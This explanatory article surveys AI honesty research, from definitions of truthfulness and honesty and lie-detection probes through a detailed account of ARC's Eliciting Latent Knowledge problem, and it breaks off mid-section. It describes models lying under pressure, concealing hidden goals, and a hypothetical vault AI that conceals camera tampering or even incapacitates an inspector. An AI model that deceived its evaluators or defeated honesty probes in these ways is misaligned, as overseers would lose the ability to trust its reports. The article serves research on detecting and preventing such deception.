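# From Rewarding Honest Answers to Reading Model Internals: How AI Honesty Research Changed

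## Honesty, training rewards and what happens inside a model

AI honesty research studies how to build AI systems that report what they know, and how to find out whether a given system does. Most of it concerns language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can use information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call this latent knowledge.

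It is hard to train a model to be honest because training relies largely on people judging its answers, and people cannot judge every answer. If they reward whatever looks right on questions nobody can check, the model may learn to give answers that look right whether or not they are true. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the researcher Paul Christiano had founded earlier that year, published a detailed account of how this could happen and why the obvious remedies fail. Much of the research since then has instead looked for evidence in the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer.

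### Truthful and honest

A system is truthful if what it says is correct, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. Evans's *Truthful and honest AI* illustrates the difference with a system that believes the Earth is flat. If it says so, it is honest but not truthful. If it says the Earth is round because that answer does better on science quizzes, it is truthful on this point but not honest.

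Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write the definitions as implications that must hold for every statement $S$, and add a term for a system whose beliefs are all correct:

$$\text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$
$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)$$

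A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. A system that believes nothing and never speaks is honest, undeluded and truthful, so a useful system must also give informative answers.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. A rule that enforced only honesty would also leave a loophole, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a falsehood and punishes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. These are good reasons when somebody can check the statement, but when nobody can, the model's own view may be the best evidence available, and honesty becomes the property to aim for. Evans and colleagues also argue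 that when an AI's actions have consequences too complex for people to evaluate, an honest system's own assessment of them could feed into its training.

Accuracy and honesty also diverge in practice. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first asked models about a fact under pressure, for example in a setting where a false statement would serve the user's goal. They then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral way, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and counted a lie whenever the answer under pressure contradicted it. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show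 that a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

The weak point of this definition is the word "belief". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the fact, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may state the fact once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact. The paper looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model believes to be false, even if they happen to be true. Two models can therefore give the same denial, word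 for word, when one is lying and the other is honest, and the text alone cannot show which is which.

### How people train a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units called neurons. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is learned in training rather than set by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the network develops its own internal representations of patterns in the data in the process.

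The adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is a single number that grows as the model's output departs from the desired one. Google's *Linear regression* describes the standard procedure, gradient descent, as a loop: calculate the loss, find which way to change the weights to reduce it, move them a little that way, and repeat until further rounds barely reduce the loss. This loop always finds the best weights for very simple models, but it isn't guaranteed to for large networks, where many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data about equally well. Inductive bias is a training procedure's tendency to favor some of these solutions, often the simpler ones, over others.

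In supervised learning, people supply questions with correct answers, called labels, and the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers and people (or a system trained to imitate their judgments) score them. The score is called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Evans lists skilled labellers, casual online workers and ordinary users clicking on headlines as possible sources of the reward, and they would clearly reward different things. The evaluator is whoever or whatever supplies the labels or the reward. In both methods, the training signal depends on the model's answer and the evaluator's verdict, so what the model holds to be true affects the signal only if it changes the answer.

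Between input and output, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what a model is representing at a given moment. The usual instrument is a probe: a small classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is true, while leaving the model itself unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In its basic form the prediction is

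$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, for a yes-or-no property usually a probability.

If a probe predicts a property well, the model's activations contain information about that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, explains that this does not show the model uses the information when it produces an answer. Latent knowledge is by definition information the model uses, so an accurate probe is not enough to show that a model has it.

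### How to score a lie detector

A lie detector scores each answer and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of lies it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their probe on two models that denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The probe reached a recall of 94% at a false positive rate of 3%.

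A detector that catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags about 3% of honest answers is less useful when lies are rare. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, 100,000 answers contain 100 lies and 99,900 honest answers. The detector would catch 94 of the lies but also flag about 3,000 honest answers, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false. This would be a serious problem for a company monitoring millions of conversations, but much less of one for an auditor asking a suspect model a few dozen pointed questions.

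Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading in the same circumstances. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, a category appears 1% of the time, so a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time but useless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall with the share of honest answers that the detector correctly lets through. The classifier that always answers "no" then scores 50%, the same as a coin flip, while the probe in the hidden-goal test scores 95.5%.

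The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. Google's *Classification* defines it as the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example, here a lie, above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with a respectable AUROC can still have poor balanced accuracy. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested one probe on models they had trained to conceal things, and found a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but it did hardly better than chance at the threshold the researchers had set beforehand on ordinary chatbot replies. Auditors often have no confirmed lies with which to reset the threshold, so the balanced accuracy may be closer to what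 they would experience.

### Where the problem stood before December 2021

The best-known proposals of the time for getting honest answers to hard questions tried to reward honesty by strengthening the evaluator. In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge who decides the reward, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the model, each working on a smaller part of it, and the answers are used to train the next version.

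Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, had mostly avoided a simpler approach, which he set out in 2021 under the name "naive training strategy". Train one model both to do some task, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. For the second part, pick questions that people can answer reliably and use their answers as labels. Then ask the model about things people cannot work out for themselves. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when somebody asks. (Christiano was after the facts that the model uses, and not an account of why it made a decision.)

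The result depends on which policy the model learns from the reliable questions. It might learn what Christiano called the intended policy, which is to translate its internal picture of the world into ordinary language. Or it might learn the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer achieves a low loss, most simply by predicting what a human would say. (ARC's later terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" refer to similar policies.) The two policies give the same answers to questions that people answer correctly, but differ where people are wrong. If somebody is blackmailing Alice and has fooled everyone who might label the data, the intended policy reports the blackmail, while the instrumental policy conceals it.

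Christiano had two main reasons to fear the instrumental policy. The first was labeling errors. If a person counting the chairs in a room misses one hidden behind something else, a model that reports the right number is penalized, while a model that predicts the person's mistake is not. With enough data, even a small advantage of this kind determines which policy training finds. The instrumental policy gains only from errors the model can predict, so Christiano had some hope of using the model itself to help clean the data.

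The second reason would hold even with perfect labels. A model that predicts events in a world full of people already needs machinery for predicting people, and the instrumental policy can reuse it. The intended policy also needs rules for translating between the model's internal representations and human language. In an example with invented numbers, Christiano supposed that the model's picture of the world takes $N$ bits to describe, with $N$ around a trillion, that the translation rules take 10,000 more, and that pointing to "what the human would answer" takes only 1,000 more. A training procedure that favours short descriptions would then produce the instrumental policy, which takes $N + 1{,}000$ bits, rather than the intended policy, which takes $N + 10{,}000$.

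Christiano also sketched a way to close the gap. The model would have two outputs, one for each policy, and would learn them together with half of its world-model, which would take $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits. It would then learn the other half, the facts about how people answer questions, under the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of trusted answers. Very few accounts of human behaviour would satisfy that condition, so specifying one of them would take fewer bits. If the condition saves 10,000 bits, the second half takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$ and the total is $N + 1{,}000$, the same as for the instrumental policy. To bring the total below that, he proposed adding cases where a more careful labelling process catches the mistakes of a simple one. He called the assumptions behind this last step "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the specifics would last.

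According to Christiano, a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to generalise as intended, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical about the whole project. He disagreed with the sceptics mostly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before calling it hard. One reader objected that questions have no "real" answers, only answers that people find useful for some purpose. Christiano granted that nobody had a precise general definition of answering honestly. But he replied that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so predicting what they would say is clearly different from answering honestly, and a strong bias towards such predictions is a problem whatever the right definition turns out to be.

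Within weeks, Christiano had a harder case, in which the model needs no prior machinery for predicting people. Suppose that the AI and the human divide up the world differently, so that the AI's internal model has no category for "tree". To answer as intended, the AI must work out what happened in its own terms and then apply a possibly very complicated map, $c$, from its concepts to human ones. It can avoid using $c$ by generating the video that a camera would record, inferring what a person would conclude from that video, and answering on that basis. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when somebody has tampered with the camera, even though the AI's own model represents the tampering. Christiano thought it plausible that the shortcut would be simpler than the intended method even under his two-output scheme, though he described the argument as shaky.

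One solution he considered was having AI assistants build better sensors, so that the observations would be harder to fake. He found it odd that this might be necessary, because people would be building physical instruments to get information the model already had.

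## A thought experiment: two ways of answering that earn the same reward

ARC's December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), also centres on a camera that somebody can tamper with. In its thought experiment, a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (machinery that acts on the room). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them instead.

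The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could perform, and outputs the footage the camera would then record. People watch predicted clips and judge how good each outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best. People can follow some of the sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so in practice they judge only the footage.

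Suppose that one sequence of actions swaps the diamond for a fake. The predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate it highly and the search doesn't rule out the plan. In the version in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, and training pushes the AI towards helping thieves do this because the reward depends on how the footage looks.

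The owner could install more cameras, point them at each other, or send somebody to look. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it, because extra sensors might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. In the worst case, the vault would incapacitate the person sent to look and write that person's report.

ARC wanted to ask the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, its computation must use information about the covered lens, because the forecast depends on it. That information is latent knowledge, and ARC named the problem of getting a model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The questions can be simple. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, a truthful "no" is enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understands how the trick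 worked.

### Two reporters

The model answers questions through a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation about what is going on. The obvious way to train the reporter is the naive strategy from Christiano's earlier posts. Here, the training questions are about clips in which a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything the AI does and any tampering is blatant. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that this reporter would also answer honestly about harder cases, because the predictor already represents the situation and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

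To look for a way this could fail, they had to specify how the predictor and the people reason. They supposed that both use a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it, and multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

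$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and working out probabilities for the rest. The predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, and infers everything else, including the later footage. A person who labels a clip fixes the later footage as well, then infers the remaining nodes of the human net, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and reads off the answer.

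The direct translator is the reporter ARC hoped to get. It converts what the predictor has inferred into the nodes of the human net. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might instead have a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and answers with the value they fall under.

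The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them and gives the answer a person would reach after watching the clip.

ARC wrote both reporters as short programs for a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. The predictor tracks every cell, while the human observers see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and infer objects from how the counts change. Carried over to the vault, the two programs compute the following. Let $w$ be a complete history that the predictor considers possible, and $P_{\text{AI}}(w)$ the probability it assigns to that history. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the reporters answer with these probabilities:

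$$\text{Direct translator: } \sum_w P_{\text{AI}}(w)\; \mathbf{1}[\text{the diamond is in the room in } w]$$

$$\text{Human simulator: } \sum_w P_{\text{AI}}(w)\; P_{\text{H}}(\text{the diamond is in the room} \mid \text{footage and actions in } w)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $P_{\text{H}}$ is the probability a person would assign. Both formulas use the predictor's probabilities, but the human simulator discards everything in $w$ except the evidence a viewer would have. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical footage. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

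### Why training cannot tell them apart

Training sees each reporter only through its loss. In a simple version, an answer costs 0 if it matches the label and 1 if it doesn't, and the loss is the average over all $n$ labelled clips:

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R_i \neq y_i]$$

Here $R_i$ is the reporter's answer about clip $i$, and $y_i$ is the label. The label is what a person concluded from the clip, so an accurate human simulator always matches it. The direct translator gives the true answer, or at least the answer that the predictor's picture implies. If people labeled every training clip correctly, the true answer is also the label, and both reporters have a loss of zero.

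The table below gives an example with invented numbers. To keep the example simple, the predictor is right about every clip and both reporters calculate perfectly.

| Clips | Answers compared with | Direct translator: mismatches | Human simulator: mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training clips, every label correct | The labels | 0 | 0 |
| The same 1,000 clips, 10 labels wrong | The labels | 10 | 0 |
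| 50 new clips of tampering that no viewer can detect | The truth | 0 | 50 |
| The same 50 clips, labelled by people who watched them | The labels | 50 | 0 |

With perfect labels, both ways of answering earn the same reward, so which one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the human simulator, and that this was enough to worry them.

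With ten wrong labels, the two reporters no longer tie. The human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99%, so an evaluator who compared scores would reject the direct translator, which is the honest one. These scores assume that all ten mistakes come from the way people interpret footage, which the human simulator reproduces. If four of them were slips of the finger, the human simulator would also get those four wrong, and its error rate would be 0.4%, compared with 1% for the direct translator.

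The last row is the most discouraging. An evaluator who suspects a weakness on hard cases might add the 50 hard clips to the training set, but if the labels come from people who saw only the footage, this penalizes the direct translator 50 more times.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem before ARC did, gave labelling errors more weight than Christiano and colleagues did. They set the errors aside because they saw several promising ways to reduce them. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong. Labellers could also recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most, which matters if a billion labels must contain no errors. And a procedure that preferred the direct translator on perfect data would presumably still prefer it if the data had a few errors.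 They saw the tie on perfect data as the deeper obstacle, because checking labels more carefully would not remove it.

### Builder and breaker

ARC looked for solutions by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a world where the strategy might fail, giving only the details that matter, such as how the predictor reasons and how people label clips. The builder says what the reporter should do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then object that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new world; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

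To win, the breaker must show that the model gives an unambiguously bad answer despite knowing better. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, for example because it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving diamonds and rooms. The answer must also be plainly wrong about something concrete, such as whether a thief swapped the diamond for a fake and ran off with it. A case where the thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years would not count. Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event took place.

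Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knowing" and did not expect one until somebody solved the problem. They instead listed signs that a model knows something. One is that the model's computation contains a feature that reliably tracks the fact, which helps the model achieve a lower loss. They thought they could manage without a definition for the time being, because every strategy they had considered failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

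A single failure in one imaginable world rules out a strategy, which is a very demanding standard. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), published nine months before the ELK report, explained the reasons for it. Most techniques for avoiding deceptive AI depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize, and nobody knows how those facts will change as models grow. A method that works in every case Christiano could think of would not depend on them. Searching for such a method might also be faster, because thinking of a way a method could fail takes less time than running an experiment. The ELK report added the concern that methods suited to human-level AI would stop working soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and too little time to replace them.

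Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story, and perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter.

Christiano and colleagues agreed that no neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but argued that a strategy meant to work in all cases has to work in this one too. They expected real models to do something like this inference among many other things, and thought it would be strange for a method to work with a messy predictor but fail with a simple one. But their argument does not show how likely this problem is in a real model, and Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

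That announcement opened the game to outsiders in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

### The operator labels her own tricks

A training set can separate the two reporters only if it includes clips that would fool a viewer, labeled by somebody who knows what really happened. ARC's first idea was to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the clips herself.

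Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this clip wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. If the training set included 50 such clips, the imitator would have 50 mismatches and the direct translator none.

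The breaker responds with a better human simulator. Instead of imitating a viewer who thinks of only three weaknesses, the bad reporter can reason with human concepts as thoroughly as its computing power allows, check all hundred, and find number 9. It would then miss a trick only when the predictor had missed it too, and in that case the direct translator would also be wrong, so the two reporters score the same again. This works because the operator, though she knew something the viewer didn't, built her plan entirely from ideas the viewer would have understood if she had explained them.

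The difference appears once a stronger AI runs the vault. It might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a transistor quirk that depends on physics no human knows. The direct translator reports the tampering. The improved human simulator, however thorough, finds nothing suspicious because the human net lacks the relevant idea. The operator could not have supplied a training example either, because she could only have triggered the quirk by accident and would have been surprised by the result.

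The Alignment Research Center asked contest entrants to allow for a world in which humans could recognize no similarity between undetectable and detectable tampering. Entrants therefore couldn't assume that a reporter would learn a general idea of tampering from enough examples of human trickery.

### AI assistants and the cost of understanding

If the problem is that people lack certain ideas, they could try to learn them before labeling anything. Christiano and colleagues used "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants might speed this up enough for human understanding to keep pace with the predictor's. An operator who understood more could then devise and label tricks that defeat even perfect reasoning in the original human net.

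Debate and iterated amplification are among the proposals for training such assistants safely. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these proposals work as their designers hope, so that the assistants do science and describe the results as honestly as their abilities, time and resources allow. Christiano had studied other possible obstacles to the proposals, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if this assumption holds.

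The remaining difference is in the computation required. Gradient descent can make any change that improves a network's predictions, while science has to proceed in steps that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. ARC's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape.

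Christiano had told a similar story about amplification in *My research methodology*. An AI finds a good model of physics by searching through a vast number of candidates, and the search is too large to divide into pieces that assistants could handle. The model predicts both camera footage and events off screen, such as what code is running on a computer. Developers fall behind their competitors if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, they may end up with a plan in which the off-screen computers hack the cameras.

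The extra computation matters because ARC wanted a solution that needs only a little more than training the AI with no safeguard. Within that limit, the best human understanding may still lack something the predictor has. A bad reporter can then make the best inferences possible from this improved human understanding. Its answers will match every label the operator and her assistants can produce, but it will fail to report any tampering that relies on what that understanding lacks.

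This budget is a strange rule in the diamond story, because an owner who learned that thieves could rob the cheap vault unseen might simply pay for better assistants or let debate decide the vault's actions. The rule makes more sense for AI development as a whole. Christiano and colleagues worried that if incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will build systems that use them, even at significant risk. Their counterexample therefore shows that debate may cost more than competing developers are willing to pay, not that debate cannot bring out what a model knows. ARC did not estimate the difference in cost. It also left open that the builder could answer the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn, at a comparable cost, anything that gradient descent can learn.

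Experiments have since tested the assumption that ARC granted. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge unopposed. On problems in code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of capability. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) used reinforcement learning to train models in another form of debate, and reported misaligned incentives despite careful efforts to match the rewards to the theory. Debate's success therefore depends on the judge and the protocol, so ARC's assumption was generous. Neither experiment measures the cost gap, because both used problems whose answers researchers could check.

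### Imitative generalization and ontology mismatch

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn about the world, perhaps people could use it to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano had worked on at OpenAI with Beth Barnes. Barnes (2021) explained it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photograph mean "husky", which fits the labelled photographs just as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. A person would find the rule about the dog much more plausible.

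Imitative generalization uses this human sense of plausibility to choose between the rules. It searches for a set of instructions, $z$, that people find believable and that would let them predict the labels in the data $D$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_{\text{H}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_{\text{H}}(y \mid x, z) \Big]$$

The first term is how plausible a person finds the instructions, considered alone. The second is how well a person who followed them would predict each label $y$ from its photograph $x$. The search requires far more of these judgments than people could make, so models learn to imitate people's judgments. People then use the instructions that the search selects, $z^*$, to label the new photographs.

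Barnes called this more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The main difficulty is choosing a form for $z$. Words may not be enough, just as a blind person would struggle to identify dogs from written instructions about individual pixels. An annotated neural network could convey more information, with notes such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But a snow detector with the note "husky" would do equally well on the labelled photographs, so the scheme relies on people judging that note implausible when they look at the rest of the network.

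In the vault example, ARC let $z$ be a change to the human Bayes net and used footage as the data. It again assumed that the technical difficulties could be solved. People would then have the best predictive net that the computing budget allowed, rather than the best one that science could reach. An operator with that net could label tricks that defeat the previous bad reporter.

The counterexample is that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the footage very well but could label only the footage. It would be worse if the familiar nodes kept their names but changed their meaning without anybody noticing. This is an ontology mismatch, which means that the model's concepts do not match human ones.

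Christiano had already shown in *My research methodology* how the search itself could produce this result. Suppose that $z$ describes the world atom by atom, and that $t$ is the extra information about which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. The plausibility of the two together is

$$\log P_{\text{H}}(z, t) = \log P_{\text{H}}(z) + \log P_{\text{H}}(t \mid z)$$

The last term cannot be positive, because a probability is never greater than 1. If $z$ already predicts the footage without $t$, adding $t$ leaves the second part of the score unchanged and can only lower the total. The search therefore drops $t$, the one piece people need to ask about the diamond.

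Christiano then found a flaw in this story, since a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains it. But a realistic model could still work at a lower level than human thought, or simply in more alien terms, and the same difficulty would arise. ARC's researchers thought that neat mismatches like the one with atoms were unlikely in practice. They worried much more about messy ones, in which a model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

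Plain questions can still be answered when an AI's model of the world does not match a human's. Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, with no single object that corresponds to a chair, and somebody asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the AI should answer "yes". If somebody has replaced it with a lookalike, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The human concept of "the same chair" explains why the chair looks as it did, and that explanation is right or wrong whatever terms the AI uses internally. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning to map between the AI's model and the human's as the core difficulty.

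ARC left open the possibility that the mapping can be found. Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to being given the code for a simulation of our universe by the aliens who run it. Human science might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that code. Once people had it, they might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to people and chairs, and the right correspondence might be obvious when they saw it. But ARC wanted a way to recognize the right correspondence for any neural network, and did not have one. Without such a test, the evaluators are searching for a reporter that fits their labels, and the human simulator fits them too.

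They were also unsure how much of the problem ontology mismatch covers, and estimated that it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty. A trained predictor might do more than inference in an unfamiliar net. For instance, it might train smaller models that have latent knowledge of their own.

After these attempts, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK. It thought a solution would probably have to "open up the black box" and make the loss depend on the model's structure as well as its answers. It did not rule out a clever scheme that makes the loss computationally hard to game, probably with the AI helping to calculate it.

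## Penalties on how the answer is computed, and why they also fell short

Because a loss that depends only on answers cannot choose between the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for other differences, such as how large a reporter is, how long it takes to answer, and which of the predictor's activations it reads. They hoped to turn one of these into a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that favours one kind of solution among those that score equally well. Training then tries to minimize

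$$L(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R)$$

where $L(R)$ is the answer loss of reporter $R$, $\Omega(R)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts (0.1 in ARC's pseudocode). When the direct translator and the human simulator tie on answer loss, the one with the smaller penalty wins whatever the value of $\lambda$. Wrong labels make this harder. If they raise the direct translator's answer loss by 0.01, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ it wins only if its penalty is smaller by more than 0.1.

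ARC argued informally for looking beyond behaviour, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of that argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no record of sunshine, so the reward cannot depend on it directly. The paper calls an agent "robustly capable" if it still chooses the best-scoring answers after any change in its environment. It proves that a training strategy that does not favour any robustly capable agent over another may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

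The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which shows that strategies that depend only on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often they would fail. The theorem does not rule out ARC's regularizers, because a penalty on the reporter's internals favours some capable agents over others.

### Penalizing size

The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including its concepts and the relationships among them. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. A penalty on the reporter's size, such as the sum of its squared weights, might therefore favour the direct translator. ARC also considered training a separate reporter for a single question. The direct translator would then need only a few definitions, while the human simulator would still need most of the human model to interpret the footage.

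The flaw is that the human simulator's size depends on the human's Bayes net, while the direct translator's size also depends on the predictor's. As an invented example, suppose the human's net has 100 concepts and takes 20,000 parameters to describe, and the direct translator needs one parameter for each predictor node used to define a concept.

| Predictor | Nodes per concept | Direct translator, all 100 concepts | Direct translator, one concept | Human simulator |
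|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Large | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Very large | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

With $m$ nodes per concept, the direct translator is smaller as long as $100m < 20{,}000$, or $m < 200$. If the questions cover only one concept, the limit rises to 20,000 nodes, but a very large predictor exceeds that too.

ARC's Game of Life example is similar. The direct translator must store the full pattern of cells for every object people recognize, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict how those objects move grow more slowly, so the human simulator is shorter for large enough objects.

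In Christiano's earlier posts, the human simulator needed little computation because it reused the predictor's knowledge of people. Here ARC allowed the reporter to have its own model of people, since a method that prevented this reuse would not rule out a reporter with its own model.

Christiano and colleagues conceded that the physical version of their story, in which a predictor reasons about ever lower levels of physics, was not very realistic, and that it could not continue forever because the world's complexity is finite. But they thought a translation might still be long, because the internals of existing neural networks already looked complicated.

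### Penalizing computation time

To answer even one simple question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole clip, while the direct translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already inferred. This suggests penalizing the reporter for the time it takes to answer.

A large predictor can cancel this advantage as well. If its net has $10^{13}$ nodes, almost any question might require reading many of them, and even a small operation on each would add up. But the direct translator can use inference the predictor has already done, a benefit it lacked when the penalty was on size. Inference can be very hard, and a human simulator that interprets the footage as well as it can must do its own from scratch, so the direct translator's saving might grow as the AI does.

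Whether it does depends on the training questions. If they never require hard inference in the human net, the human simulator's running time stays roughly fixed, and translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is big enough. Some questions are hard. If the camera shows an encrypted message, for example, working out the original text could take a prohibitive amount of computation. But the predictor cannot decrypt it either, so neither reporter could answer and the question would not favour either one. A useful question would have to be one that the predictor has already solved, that is hard to solve again from the footage, and that somebody can label correctly.

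ARC did not know how to build such a dataset but could not rule out that one existed. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones. They would also have accepted a reporter that was not fully honest. If the fastest reporter used direct translation internally as a shortcut, training would still have found the translation, which they considered the hardest part, even if the reporter sometimes answered dishonestly.

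### Penalizing late information

The predictor works out that a thief has taken the diamond on its way to working out what the camera will show. A reporter that waits for the finished footage is therefore suspicious. ARC's next penalty charges the reporter both for its own computation and for the computation the predictor had to do to produce the activations it reads:

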